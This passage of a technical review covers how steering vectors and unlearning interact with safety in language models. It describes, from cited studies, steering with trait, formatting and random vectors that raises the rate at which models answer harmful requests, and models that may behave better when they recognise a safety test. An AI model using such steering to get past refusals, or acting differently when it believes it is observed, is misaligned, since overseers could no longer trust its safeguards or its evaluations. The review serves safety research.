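A more serious problem is that one direction's effect can depend on another even when ablating either leaves the other unchanged. Suppose that the layer adds max(0, h₁ + h₂ − 1) to a third coordinate, h₃, which determines whether the model refuses. If the activation starts at (1, 1, 0), h₃ becomes 1. Ablating either h₁ or h₂ keeps h₃ at 0 without changing the other, so each coordinate affects refusal here only when the other is present.

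Measuring effects on behaviour can reveal this dependence. Ablating h₁ or h₂ lowers h₃ by 1, and ablating both also lowers it by 1. If their contributions were independent, ablating both would lower it by 2. The larger effect of ablating several refusal directions together is therefore better evidence about mechanisms than the cosines are. But the gains shrank as the researchers ablated more directions, which could mean the directions partly share a mechanism, or only that few refusals were left to remove.

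Directions found by optimisation may also exploit connections that the model does not normally use. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a model in which one coordinate, n, controls whether the next verb is singular (−1) or plural (1). An added coordinate, g, is −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman" but has no outgoing connections, so it cannot affect anything. The activations (g, n) are then (−1, −1) for "the man" and (1, −1) for "the woman". Along the direction halfway between the two axes, their readings are −1.41 and 0. Changing the reading for "the man" to match that for "the woman" moves its activation to (0, 0), which shifts n halfway towards the plural. Gender now seems to influence the verb, although the model never uses g.

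Sutter and colleagues found such spurious features in trained models too, in tests of grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. They think it is hard even to define what it means for two directions to operate independently in a neural network, and they offer only conditions they believe are generally sufficient for independence.

If ablating u weakens v, it makes little difference to someone planning an edit whether the model normally uses the connection between them, because the side effect occurs either way. The distinction is important for explaining refusal, because the number of independent directions that a search can find may differ from the number of mechanisms at work when nobody intervenes.

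## Steering vectors that overlap with refusal and other safety behaviour

A steering vector v for an unrelated trait can change how often a model refuses harmful requests. Adding v at strength α shifts the activation's component along the refusal direction r by α(r·v), so the cosine between v and r should predict the effect on safety. In experiments it usually does, but removing v's component along r undoes only a small share of the damage to safety.

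### Predicting the safety effect from one cosine

Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, computed mean-difference vectors for nine traits with no intended link to refusal. The traits included sycophancy, openness, hallucination, opposition to LGBTQ rights and awareness of being a language model. The researchers steered six chat models with these vectors and gave the models 100 harmful requests, either unchanged or combined with one of two simple prompt attacks. Another language model judged whether the answers were harmful, and the attack success rate is the share of requests that received a harmful answer.

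Steering usually moved this rate by less than 15 percentage points on unchanged requests, but often raised it by more than 30 points when combined with an attack. The largest increase was 57 points and the largest decrease was 50. Steering towards sycophancy or openness generally raised the rate, while steering towards coordination with other AIs lowered it. A lower rate did not always mean that a model was better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones. The vector for opposing LGBTQ rights made Qwen models refuse more harmful requests, but also many more harmless ones. The self-awareness vector reduced refusals of both.

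For each vector, Li and colleagues calculated the slope of attack success rate against steering strength by subtracting the rate at −1.5 from the rate at 1.5 and dividing by 3. They then tested how well the vector's cosine with the refusal direction predicted this slope. The table shows the share of variance explained (R²). The last column shows how much the average absolute change in attack success shrank after they removed the refusal component from the vectors.

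| Model | R², unchanged requests | R², attack A | R², attack B | Reduction after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.66 | 0.02 | 0.88 | 11% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.94 | 25% |
| Gemma 7B | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.64 | 15% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 20% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 20% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 19% |

The main result holds only for attack A, where the cosine explains at least 85% of the variance in five models but 2% in the smallest, the 3B model. In the other two settings, the 3B model fits the pattern and some larger models fit it less well. The cosine may have explained so little for the 3B model under attack A because steering changed its attack success by only 1.4 points on average, which left little to predict. But Llama's average change on unchanged requests was almost as small, and the cosine predicted it well.

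Each regression appears to use nine points, one per trait, since nine points would give the p-value of 0.696 reported for the 3B model's correlation of 0.15. With so few points, a correlation of −0.92, as in Qwen 7B under attack A, has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.66 to −0.98, so the true R² could be anywhere from 0.43 to 0.97. The trait vectors also overlap with each other, so they provide less information than nine independent vectors would. The sign of the correlation is more certain than the share of variance explained, because it was negative in 17 of the 18 combinations of model and setting.

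Li and colleagues also conclude that larger models are more sensitive to overlap. Under attack A, a 0.1 difference in cosine was associated with a difference of about 4 points per unit of steering strength in Llama 7B and 19 points in Qwen 32B. However, cosine does not depend on the length of the steering vector. If the vectors were longer in the larger models, the same cosine would mean a larger shift along the refusal direction.

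### Why prediction can be strong and repair weak

To test whether the overlap causes the change in safety, Li and colleagues projected the refusal direction out of each steering vector. This reduced the average effect in all 18 combinations, so the refusal component probably causes some of the change. It doesn't cause all of it, because most of the effect remained.

One explanation is that refusal depends on several directions, as the work on representational independence found. Suppose a second direction s, orthogonal to r, affects refusal as strongly as r does, and v·s is four times v·r for every trait vector v. The total effect is then proportional to 5(v·r). If the trait vectors all have the same length, the cosine with r predicts the effect perfectly, but removing the component along r removes only a fifth of the effect.

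A common cause could produce such a stable ratio. For example, the trait vectors might contain different amounts of a general tendency to agree with the user, which has components along both r and s. A vector's cosine with r would then indicate how much of this tendency it contains, but the overlap with r would not be the main way the vector weakens refusal.

Later layers could also restore the removed component, since they can write along r in response to an orthogonal vector. Li and colleagues suggest that the repair is incomplete both for this reason and because refusal has several dimensions.

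The cosine predicts the slope of attack success against steering strength, while the effect of removing the refusal component is measured by the average absolute change in attack success. Suppose steering raises attack success by 10 points at strength 1.5 and by 6 points at −1.5. The slope reflects only the 4-point difference, but the average absolute change is 8 points. If removing the refusal component made both increases 8 points, the slope would fall to zero and the average absolute change would still be 8. The cosine can therefore predict the slope well even when much of the damage occurs whether steering is positive or negative.

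### Learning which component to remove

In *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, Li and Kasneci (2026) learn a unit vector u for each steering vector v, rather than assuming that the harmful component of v lies along the refusal direction. They replace v with v − u(u·v) and rescale the result to the original length of v.

Training adjusts u so that the steered model refuses harmful requests at least as readily as the unsteered model, as measured by the probabilities of typical refusal words at the start of an answer. The output must also stay close to what the original vector produced on prompts about the trait, and refusal words must not become more likely on harmless requests that look suspicious. The weight on each of these two constraints rises while the model violates it and falls otherwise.

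The researchers tested vectors for corrigibility, power-seeking and self-awareness on unchanged requests and under six attacks, three of which they had not used in training. The table shows attack success rates in percent at steering strength 1. The mean covers all traits and settings, and the worst case is the highest single rate.

| Condition | Qwen 7B, mean (worst) | Qwen 14B, mean (worst) | Llama 3.1 8B, mean (worst) |
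|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.5 (43.5) | 9.0 (20.6) | 1.5 (4.7) |
| Original vector | 35.0 (63.5) | 26.8 (59.5) | 12.5 (51.2) |
| Refusal component removed | 33.6 (61.4) | 18.8 (35.9) | 10.8 (51.4) |
| Learned component removed | 15.7 (29.5) | 7.5 (20.3) | 2.3 (8.3) |

Removing the refusal component undid about 13% of the mean increase in Qwen 7B, 45% in Qwen 14B and 15% in Llama. Removing the learned component undid 93% of the increase in Llama and more than 100% in the Qwen models. The corrected vectors' effect on the traits was 105% of the original in Qwen 7B, 113% in Llama and 88% in Qwen 14B. Refusals of harmless requests changed little, although refusals of borderline ones rose by up to 4 points in Llama compared with the original vector.

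The correction also worked at strengths beyond those used in training, with some exceptions. At strength 1.5, the original corrigibility vector raised the success rate of one attack on Llama by 47.2 points, and the corrected vector still raised it by 12.5.

Li and Kasneci conclude that the harm and the intended effect are largely separable. This fairly describes the trade-off they achieved, but their method does more than remove a harmful part. Under one attack on Qwen 7B, the corrected vectors lowered attack success by 25 points at strength −1.5 and by 12.5 points at 1.5, compared with no steering. A linear effect on refusal would change sign when the vector is reversed, so the additional safety must come from non-linear effects. Training could exploit these effects because it rewards more refusal than the unsteered model shows.

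The success of a single direction also doesn't mean that the harm is one-dimensional. The researchers removed two, four or eight learned directions at once and found no better trade-off. But for a single steering vector, removing several directions is mathematically equivalent to removing one suitably chosen direction. If the columns of a matrix S are orthonormal directions, removing all of them subtracts SSᵀv from the steering vector v, and so does removing the single direction along SSᵀv. Any difference between the results must therefore come from the search for directions, not from the number of safety dimensions in the model.

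The directions learned for the three traits had cosines between 0.24 and 0.84 with each other, which is consistent with each trait overlapping with a different mixture of several safety-related directions. Steering Qwen 7B with a sycophancy vector raised the attack success rate by 10.6 points, and removing the average of the three directions from the vector reduced that increase to 4.7 points. Removing a direction learned for sycophancy itself brought the rate 5.5 points below the unsteered level. Traits seem to share part of the harmful component, but not enough for one correction to work for all of them.

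### Steering vectors from harmless data

Developers may use steering to make a product more convenient, without meaning to change safety-related traits. *Steering Externalities* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2026) tested two such uses on three chat models. One vector made the models more willing to comply, and the other made them answer in JSON. Both vectors came entirely from harmless instructions.

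With the compliance vector, Llama 3 8B answered 38.5% of 400 harmful requests, up from 2%. This is unsurprising because the researchers built the vector by contrasting refusals with compliant answers and reversing the resulting refusal vector. It therefore overlapped with refusal by construction, even though the requests in the data were harmless.

The JSON vector is a better test because it is the mean difference between the same prompts with and without a formatting instruction. In Llama 2 7B, it raised the share of valid JSON answers from 61% to 74%, but it also raised the share of harmful requests answered from 0% to 11.5%. Under an automated prompt attack, the share of harmful requests answered rose from 77% to 88.75%. Under two other attacks, it rose by 4 and 6 points, but each was tested on only 50 requests, so the increases are two and three more requests answered.

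Xiong and colleagues propose the same mechanism as for trait vectors, in which v overlaps with the direction w that the model uses to detect harmfulness, so steering makes a harmful request look harmless to the model. To support this, they plotted the activations in two dimensions with t-SNE, which places similar points close together. With JSON steering, 58.2% of the harmful requests fell on the harmless side of a line drawn in the plot. This is weak evidence, because t-SNE distorts distances and angles, and a line in its output doesn't correspond to a fixed direction in activation space. Measuring w·v directly would be a better test.

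Their other measurements are also consistent with an explanation that doesn't involve overlap. Steering changed the model's predictions most at the first few words of the answer, where a refusal normally begins. An answer that opens with a JSON bracket has already skipped the usual "I'm sorry", and the model may then continue in that format. In that case, removing a harmfulness component from the vector would not restore the missing opening, so a different remedy would be needed.

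### Whether any overlap is needed

Random vectors provide a test because they have almost no overlap with any particular direction. In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) steered models with 1,000 random vectors on 100 harmful requests that the unsteered models always refused. With vectors 0.75 times as long as a typical activation, Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers in 4.6% of cases, and its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell by less than 1%. With vectors half as long as a typical activation, Qwen 2.5 7B gave harmful answers in 3.8% of cases.

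Steering Llama with sparse autoencoder features, chosen at random from those with identifiable meanings, also produced harmful answers in 4.6% of cases, though at a later layer. Of 1,000 such features, 817 led to a harmful answer to at least one request. The most harmful ones represented innocuous concepts such as brand identity or verbs that express possibility. No feature worked on more than 35 of the 100 requests, and success on one type of request was a poor predictor of success on another, so testing a vector on a few harmful requests is not enough to show that it is safe.

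The 30 most harmful features had an average cosine similarity of 0.027 with the refusal direction, compared with a typical size of 0.016 for random vectors. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the features do not work by simple alignment with the refusal direction, and suggest that steering disrupts the non-linear processing that produces refusals.

A steering vector could weaken refusal through normalisation, even if it overlaps with no other direction. Adding an orthogonal vector of length 0.75 to an activation of length 1 gives a vector of length 1.25. When the next layer rescales its input to a fixed length, all the original activation's components shrink to 80% of their former size, including any signal that the request is harmful. This cannot be the whole explanation, because vectors of equal length would then all affect the same requests.

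Another of their results suggests that overlaps too small to notice in single vectors can add up to a strong effect. The researchers averaged 20 random vectors that had each produced a harmful answer to the same request. The average vector produced about four times as many harmful answers to other requests as random vectors did, though it worked less well in a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. If the successful vectors had nothing in common, their average would be another random vector. But if each had a cosine of 0.03 with some shared direction, averaging would cancel most of the unrelated parts, and the average would have a cosine of about 0.13 with that direction.

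The results for trait vectors and random vectors are compatible. Steering far enough in almost any direction causes occasional failures, and steering in a direction that overlaps with refusal causes many more failures or prevents them, depending on the sign. A near-zero cosine with the refusal direction makes large damage less likely but does not make a vector safe.

### Effects on other safety behaviours

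Refusal is only one of the behaviours that steering can disturb. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, steered three models to answer harmful requests, hallucinate less or show less bias, and measured the effects on 17 datasets. They compared five methods, including directional ablation and adding mean-difference vectors. If yᵢ is the original score on dataset i and yᵢ′ the score after steering, their measure of entanglement is

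√(average of (yᵢ′ − yᵢ)² over all datasets outside the target behaviour)

Squaring keeps gains and losses from cancelling, but it also means that improvements count as entanglement.

The largest changes were in social behaviours, such as sycophancy and trying to prolong a conversation, and in moral and political judgements. The largest average change in any of these groups exceeded 10% in Llama 3.1 8B and was around 5% in the other two models. Reasoning changed by less than 2% on average, so a developer who checked only reasoning would miss most of the side effects.

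Steering models to answer harmful requests also made them consistently more sycophantic and more inclined to prolong conversations. Its effect on moral judgement and explicit bias ranged from severe damage in Llama to almost none in Qwen 2.5 7B. Steering against hallucination moved political answers to the left in Gemma 2 2B and to the right in Llama. Steering only under certain conditions is meant to limit side effects, but in one test on Llama, steering against hallucination this way still made the model more biased and more willing to answer harmful requests.

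These reversals between models suggest that the side effects depend on more than the meaning of the concepts. The reversals could come from different overlaps in each model, from the contrast data or from later layers. The entanglement score cannot distinguish these causes, because it measures changes in behaviour rather than angles between vectors.

The methods also differed in how much they changed the target behaviour relative to the entanglement they caused. When the goal was to make models answer harmful requests, this ratio was 6.0 to 9.4 across the three models for a version of projection that also adjusts for the average activation, and 0 to 0.9 for adding a mean-difference vector. The ratios for addition were low partly because it changed the target behaviour so little, so they do not mean that it caused more damage.

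### Steering only on harmful requests

When the goal is to strengthen refusal, adding the same refusal vector to every activation also pushes the model to refuse harmless requests. AlphaSteer, a method by Sheng, Shen and colleagues, instead makes the push depend on the activation:

h + λΔh

Here Δ is a learned matrix and λ sets the steering strength. The method constrains Δ so that Δh is approximately zero for harmless activations, and trains Δ so that Δh is close to the refusal vector r for harmful ones. The first condition is called a null-space constraint because a matrix's null space is the set of vectors it maps to zero.

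Suppose that activations are two-dimensional, and that harmless ones have the form (x, 0) and harmful ones the form (x, 1). If a matrix maps each activation (x, y) to yr, and the result is added to the activation, harmless activations stay unchanged and harmful ones shift by r. This works even if r overlaps with other concepts, because nothing is added to harmless activations. It fails if harmful activations have no component outside the space that harmless ones span. In real models, a large set of harmless activations varies at least slightly in every direction. The requirement that they stay unchanged can therefore be enforced only along the directions in which they vary most, so it holds only approximately.

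In *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) tested this protection on requests close to the boundary between harmful and harmless. For each of four models, they took 50 harmful requests that the model had answered and generated 19 harmful variants and 10 harmless neighbours of each request. Half of the neighbours kept the structure of the request and half reused its harmful words. Before steering, the models refused 18–40% of the harmful requests and answered 97–99% of the harmless neighbours. The table compares AlphaSteer (AS) with adding a constant refusal vector (CV). All figures are percentages except the changes in MMLU accuracy, which are in percentage points.

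| Model | Harmful refused, AS | Harmful refused, CV | Harmless answered, AS | Harmless answered, CV | MMLU, AS | MMLU, CV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 92.5 | 95.6 | 94.2 | 66.8 | −4.9 | −20.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 73.2 | 89.9 | 95.8 | 63.2 | −10.3 | −21.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.7 | 88.4 | 73.8 | 47.8 | −2.5 | −6.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 65.8 | 87.1 | 94.8 | 28.4 | −10.2 | −17.2 |

AlphaSteer preserved far more harmless answers than the constant vector in every model. It refused nearly as many harmful requests as the constant vector in Qwen and Llama, but in Mistral and Gemma it failed to refuse many that the constant vector refused. In Llama, it also refused about a quarter of the harmless neighbours of harmful requests. These were mainly neighbours that shared the harmful request's structure rather than its vocabulary, so the matrix seems to have responded partly to the request's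 form.

The losses on MMLU are more surprising, since its questions are harmless and a perfect constraint would not affect them. They probably occur because the constraint protects only inputs that resemble the harmless examples used to fit the matrix, and exam questions may produce activations outside those examples' main directions. MMLU is also not a reliable measure of damage near the boundary. Another conditional method lowered Llama's MMLU score by only 0.07 points but reduced the share of harmless neighbours it answered by 26.3 points.

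### Suppressing the awareness of being tested

Developers also use steering to evaluate models. A model that recognises a safety test might behave better than it would in ordinary use. To check this, researchers can suppress an internal representation of "this is a test" and see whether the model behaves worse. Anthropic did this in 2025 when it tested Claude Sonnet 4.5.

A steering vector for test awareness may overlap with harm-related directions, which could make the results of steering misleading. Safety tests contain harmful requests and suspicious scenarios more often than ordinary conversations do, so a vector computed by contrasting the two may partly encode harmfulness. Subtracting it would then also weaken the model's representation of harmfulness. The model might behave worse because it no longer detects the harm, even if it had never adjusted its behaviour to being tested.

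A common control is to repeat the experiment with random vectors or random features, which shows how much bad behaviour comes from disturbing the model at all. The results of Korznikov and colleagues show that this control is necessary. But it cannot rule out overlap with the refusal direction as a cause, because random vectors have almost no such overlap. A stricter control would use vectors unrelated to testing that have the same length as the test vector and the same cosine with the refusal direction. The trait vectors of Li and colleagues are natural candidates, since some of them weaken refusal by tens of points but have no connection to tests.

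Removing the refusal component from the test vector is a useful but insufficient check, because it repaired little in other vectors. Contrasting prompts that make the same request and differ only in whether the context suggests a test would be better, since this avoids the contamination from the start. Researchers can also apply the vector where the model has no reason to suspect a test. If the model answers plainly harmful requests there too, the vector weakens refusal in general.

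A vector that suppresses a model's awareness of being tested may also weaken its recognition of harm. This confound matters less if the model still behaves well, since that is stronger evidence of safety than good behaviour with only the awareness suppressed. Researchers would still have to show that the vector suppressed the awareness, because a vector that failed to do so could also leave behaviour unchanged.

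## Unlearning methods that project updates away from retained knowledge

Unlearning changes a model's weights so that it behaves as if it had never seen the forget set. Retraining from scratch without that data would achieve this, but it costs too much for a large model. Most methods instead continue training with two goals, raising the loss (the prediction error) on the forget set and keeping it low on the retain set. In the simplest version, they minimise

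−L_f + αL_r

where L_f and L_r are the losses on the forget and retain sets and α sets the weight on retention. Raising L_f alone, known as gradient ascent, can destroy the model. When Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility*, applied it to a model with 7 billion parameters, accuracy on hazardous questions fell to 24.5%, but accuracy on ordinary exam questions also fell, from 60.8% to 24.3%. Guessing would give 25%.

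### RMU and its random direction

Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) comes from *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), which also introduced a widely used set of multiple-choice questions on biological, chemical and cyber weapons. RMU compares activations at one layer and changes weights only in that layer and the two before it. It minimises

average of |h′ − cu|² over the forget set + α × average of |h′ − h|² over the retain set

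Here h and h′ are the activations of the original and updated models, u is a fixed random vector of length 1, and c sets the length of the target.

In *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, Dang, Pham and colleagues explain why this works. If all forget-set activations end up near cu, the later layers receive almost the same input whatever the question, and the model gives wrong or meaningless answers with low confidence. Attacks that search for a harmful prompt by following gradients also fail, because changing the prompt hardly changes the activation. But RMU works poorly in middle and later layers, where activations are longer than c and training does not bring them to the target. Dang and colleagues fix this by making the target's length proportional to the original activation's length.

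RMU does not require u to be orthogonal to the retained concepts, because the second loss term keeps retain-set activations close to their original values whatever the direction of u. It does assume that u represents no concept used by later layers, since otherwise forget-set text would express that concept. This is a reasonable guess for a random vector in high dimensions. However, RMU draws each entry of u uniformly between 0 and 1 before scaling. The entries average 1/2 and their squares average 1/3, so two independent draws have a cosine of about (1/4)/(1/3) = 0.75. Each draw also has a cosine of about 0.87 with the vector whose entries are all equal. If later layers respond to that vector's direction, every draw would affect them, so repeating the experiment with a new u would be a weak check. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) includes a variant that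 adds a Gaussian random vector to the original activation. Gaussian entries can have either sign, so different draws are nearly orthogonal.

An earlier version of RMU, called CUT, used a meaningful direction, the difference between activations for "You are a novice at" and "You are an expert at" a hazardous topic. In Zephyr 7B, CUT lowered accuracy on the biological questions from 65.5% to 29.3%, while accuracy on MMLU fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. RMU also preserved overall MMLU accuracy but removed much of the model's accuracy in virology and computer security, the subjects closest to the forget set. The retain set consisted of general Wikipedia articles, which do not distinguish hazardous knowledge from related harmless knowledge. CUT worked better without the harmless biology and computing texts that the researchers had also collected, because training on closely related text could reteach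 the model the forgotten material. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) criticises RMU's perturbation for treating all features alike, even where hazardous and harmless knowledge share representations.

### Removing the part of the update that harms retention

RMU balances forgetting against retention with the weight α. Projection methods instead prohibit certain changes. Let g_f and g_r be the gradients of the forget and retain losses with respect to the weights. A small step along g_f raises the forget loss, and it changes the retain loss in proportion to g_r·g_f. Gradient projection, also called gradient surgery, replaces g_f with

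g_f − g_r (g_r·g_f)/(g_r·g_r)

The result is orthogonal to g_r, so a small enough step along it leaves the retain loss almost unchanged.

Suppose the retain gradient is (1, 0). Projection turns a forget update of (3, 4) into (0, 4), which has 80% of the original length. It turns an update of (4.9, 1), which is about as long, into (0, 1), which has about 20%. In general, the update keeps √(1 − cos²) of its length, where cos is the cosine between the forget and retain gradients. The first-order rise in the forget loss shrinks more than the length because, for a given learning rate, it is proportional to the squared length of the projected update. It falls to 64% of its original value for (3, 4) and to 4% for (4.9, 1).

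Probing and steering often assume that directions are orthogonal, whereas these unlearning methods make each update orthogonal to the directions associated with retained knowledge, whatever the original angle was. If the update overlaps with those directions, projection removes the overlapping part, which weakens forgetting.

Protecting the average retain loss also doesn't necessarily protect every retained example. If two examples have gradients (1, 1) and (1, −1), their average is (1, 0). The projected update (0, 4) leaves the average loss unchanged to first order, but it raises the loss on one example and lowers it on the other by the same amount. Projecting away from both gradients would protect both examples, but in two dimensions it would leave no update.

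In *UNO*, Mandal and Gottwald (2025) found that gradient surgery could still ruin an image generator unless they tuned the step size carefully. They instead add a term to the retain loss that rewards orthogonality between the two gradients, so that training moves the model to parameters where the gradients conflict less. They report much faster unlearning without ruining the generator, but they tested only image models.

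### The optimiser's geometry

Most training uses an optimiser such as Adam, which rescales the gradient separately for each weight. After this rescaling, a projected update may no longer be orthogonal to the retain gradient. Suppose the retain gradient is (1, 1) and the projected forget update is (1, −1). If the optimiser halves the second entry, the step becomes (1, −0.5), and its inner product with the retain gradient is 0.5 instead of 0.

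Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric-disentanglement Unlearning*, therefore define orthogonality with the optimiser's own inner product,

⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀHv

where H is a matrix that describes the rescaling. In the example, H has 1 and 2 on its diagonal, and the rescaled retain gradient is (1, 0.5). Removing its component from (1, −0.5) under this inner product leaves (0.67, −0.67), which does have a zero ordinary inner product with the original retain gradient (1, 1).

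Their central result is that, to first order, an update leaves the loss on each retained example unchanged if and only if it is orthogonal, in this geometry, to every retain gradient. This follows from the definitions, because the first-order change in a loss is the inner product of its gradient with the update. Among orthogonal updates of a given length, the one along the projected forget gradient raises the forget loss fastest.

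### What remains at second order

The guarantee covers only the first-order change. If Δθ is the change in the weights and S is the matrix of second derivatives of the retain loss, a step orthogonal to the retain gradient still changes the retain loss by about

½ Δθ·(SΔθ)

Zhou and colleagues bound this term by (K/2)|Δθ|², where K is an upper bound on how fast the retain gradient changes as the weights move. Both K and the length |Δθ| are measured in the optimiser's geometry.

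For example, if the retain loss is x + y²/2, its gradient at (0, 0) is (1, 0). Steps of (0, 0.1) and (0, 1) from that point are both orthogonal to the gradient, but the first raises the loss by 0.005 and the second by 0.5. Taking two steps of length 0.5, with the second orthogonal to the recomputed gradient, raises the loss by only about 0.23. Smaller steps with more frequent projections therefore reduce the damage, but they require more computation.

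Overlap makes this second-order term more important. To recover the forgetting lost by projecting (4.9, 1), the projected step would have to be five times as long as the original, which would multiply the bound by 25. For (3, 4), it would have to be only 1.25 times as long, which would multiply the bound by about 1.6. Geometric-disentanglement Unlearning also takes steps that lower the retain loss, and their effect can outweigh the second-order term if the step size is small enough.

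Zhou and colleagues added their projection to eight existing unlearning methods. One test used TOFU, a set of questions about 200 invented authors. The model learns about all of them and then has to forget some. Extraction strength measures how easily the model reproduces memorised answers. When a 3-billion-parameter Llama model had to forget 5% of the authors using a method called SimNPO, adding the projection lowered extraction strength from 0.247 to 0.109 on the forget set and raised it from 0.607 to 0.798 on the retain set. Forgetting improved even though the projection removes part of the forget update, possibly because the forget and retain steps no longer cancelled each other.

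The trade-off between unlearning and retention is clearer in the results on hazardous knowledge. The table gives Zephyr 7B's accuracy in percent. Before unlearning, the model scored 44.5% on the cybersecurity questions and 58.5% on MMLU.

| Method | Cybersecurity, original | Cybersecurity, with projection | MMLU, original | MMLU, with projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WGA | 24.6 | 38.2 | 25.5 | 55.0 |
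| NPO | 34.6 | 36.7 | 54.2 | 55.2 |
| SimNPO | 41.9 | 41.8 | 56.6 | 56.6 |

With WGA, projection restored most of the model's general ability but also most of its hazardous knowledge. Without projection, WGA had made the model forget nearly everything, so its low score on hazardous knowledge was not selective forgetting. Zhou and colleagues argue that projection does not weaken forgetting, because the projected step still raises the forget loss unless the forget gradient lies entirely in the span of the retain gradients. The loss does still rise, but it can rise much more slowly than it would without projection.

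### Requiring zero change on retained activations

Null-space methods apply the constraint to activations instead of gradients. For a layer with weights W, they enforce the condition introduced in the first section:

ΔW h = 0 for every retained activation h

To enforce this, let the columns of V be orthogonal directions of length 1 that span the retained activations. Any update of the form

ΔW = M(I − VVᵀ)

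meets the condition, because (I − VVᵀ)h = 0 for those activations. The matrix M is free, and training or a formula chooses it to produce forgetting.

This condition is stricter than gradient projection. The gradient of a loss with respect to W is δhᵀ, where δ is the gradient with respect to the layer's output, so the first-order change in the loss is δ·(ΔW h). Belieni, Erthal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* that ΔW h = 0 makes this change zero for every example and every differentiable loss. The protection can also be exact for steps of any size. If an example's input to one layer stays the same and ΔW h = 0 there, the layer's output stays the same, and so does the input to the next layer. They repeat this argument through the model to prove that the final output does not change if the condition holds at every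 layer and nothing else in the model changes.

In the running example, suppose that retained text produces activations along a = (1, 0) and forget-set text produces activations along b = (0.6, 0.8). The projection leaves only (0, 0.8) of b for the update to act on. The update can still shift the layer's output for b by any vector t, by setting ΔW = tqᵀ with q = (0, 1.25), which has a dot product of 1 with b and 0 with a. Because q has length 1.25, the weight change must be 25% larger than if a and b were orthogonal. At a cosine of 0.98, it must be about five times as large. A large update strongly affects any activation outside the retain set's span, while penalizing large updates weakens forgetting.

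As with AlphaSteer, the constraint can hold only approximately in real models. UUE, the method of Wang and colleagues, computes the eigenvectors of the sum of hhᵀ over the retain set and allows updates only along those with eigenvalues below a threshold γ. The total change in the layer's output on the retain set is then at most √γ times the size of the update. A lower threshold protects the retain set better but leaves fewer directions for forgetting.

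UUE inserts an extra matrix after the feed-forward part of several middle layers and leaves the original weights unchanged. For each forget-set activation, it finds a nearby activation that makes the original answer more likely, then pushes the layer's output towards the negative of that activation. It computes the best permitted update directly from a formula.

When the 1.5-billion-parameter Phi model had to forget 1% of the TOFU authors, UUE lowered the overlap between the model's answers and the original ones from 0.95 to 0.32 on the forget set, but only from 0.93 to 0.92 on the retain set. A model retrained without the forgotten authors scored 0.44 on the forget set, so UUE reduced the overlap more than leaving those authors out of training did. Some of the model's replies after UUE were also incomplete or incoherent. Lowering γ from 0.01 to 0.001 raised the forget-set overlap slightly,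 to 0.33, while raising γ to 0.1 hardly improved forgetting and lowered the retain-set overlap to 0.91.

The null-space constraint protected retained knowledge less well when the forget set was hazardous knowledge. In Zephyr 7B, accuracy on the biological questions fell from 64.5% to 37.0% and on the cybersecurity questions from 44.5% to 33.8%. Accuracy on harmless MMLU questions, with a focus on subjects close to these topics, also fell, from 60.8% to 48.7%, while RMU lowered it to 42.4%. One possible reason for the loss is that the constraint's guarantee covers only activations like those in the retain set.

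In *KUDA*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) relax the null space because a strict one can block too much of the forget update when the knowledge to be forgotten is entangled with the knowledge to be retained. They also search for the layers that store the target knowledge. They report nearly complete forgetting, with losses in general performance of 1.7% on the hazardous-knowledge benchmark and 3.1% on MUSE, a benchmark of books and news articles.

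### Repeated requests

Developers may receive many requests to delete data over a model's lifetime. Each round of unlearning can restore knowledge that an earlier round removed, or push the model further in directions that earlier rounds already damaged. Belieni and colleagues therefore project each update away from the activations of earlier forget sets instead of those of the retain set. Their method, COP, stores the main directions of these activations at each layer and applies the projection to the whole gradient, including the part from the retain loss.

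The experiments tested COP with four unlearning methods on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. Each of five requests required the model to forget two TOFU authors. Utility combines performance on retained authors, real authors and general facts, and was 0.667 before unlearning. The overlap with answers that the model should have forgotten, shown in the last column, was originally 0.93.

| Method | Utility after one request | Utility after five | Overlap with forgotten answers after five |
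|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.641 | 0.224 | 0.07 |
| Gradient ascent with COP | 0.641 | 0.566 | 0.38 |
| NPO | 0.658 | 0.456 | 0.21 |
| NPO with COP | 0.614 | 0.571 | 0.33 |
| SimNPO | 0.613 | 0.554 | 0.36 |
| SimNPO with COP | 0.614 | 0.600 | 0.38 |
| Training on "I don't know" | 0.634 | 0.056 | 0.03 |
| The same with COP | 0.635 | 0.477 | 0.04 |

COP preserved more utility in every case, usually with somewhat weaker forgetting. SimNPO is the cleanest comparison because both versions had almost the same utility after the first request and forgot to a similar degree. With NPO, the versions already differed after the first request, when there was nothing to project away from. Belieni and colleagues tuned each version separately, so differences in settings may explain part of the later difference too.

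The exact guarantee did not apply in these experiments because COP stored at most 256 directions per request and layer, the optimiser rescaled the gradient after the projection, and some weights were outside the constraint. Storing more directions would protect earlier deletions better but leave fewer directions for new ones. At 256 directions per request, a layer with 2,048 inputs could run out of unprotected directions after eight requests. Even if some remain, a request fails at a layer when its activations lie entirely in the protected space, which can happen when it concerns the same subject as earlier requests.

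### Dual-use knowledge

Overlap is greatest when harmful and legitimate work need almost the same knowledge. Attacking and defending a computer system, for example, involve the same vocabulary and many of the same facts. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (Ronchetti, 2026) builds the protected space from harmless requests that closely match hazardous ones, because general text may not cover the activations most at risk.

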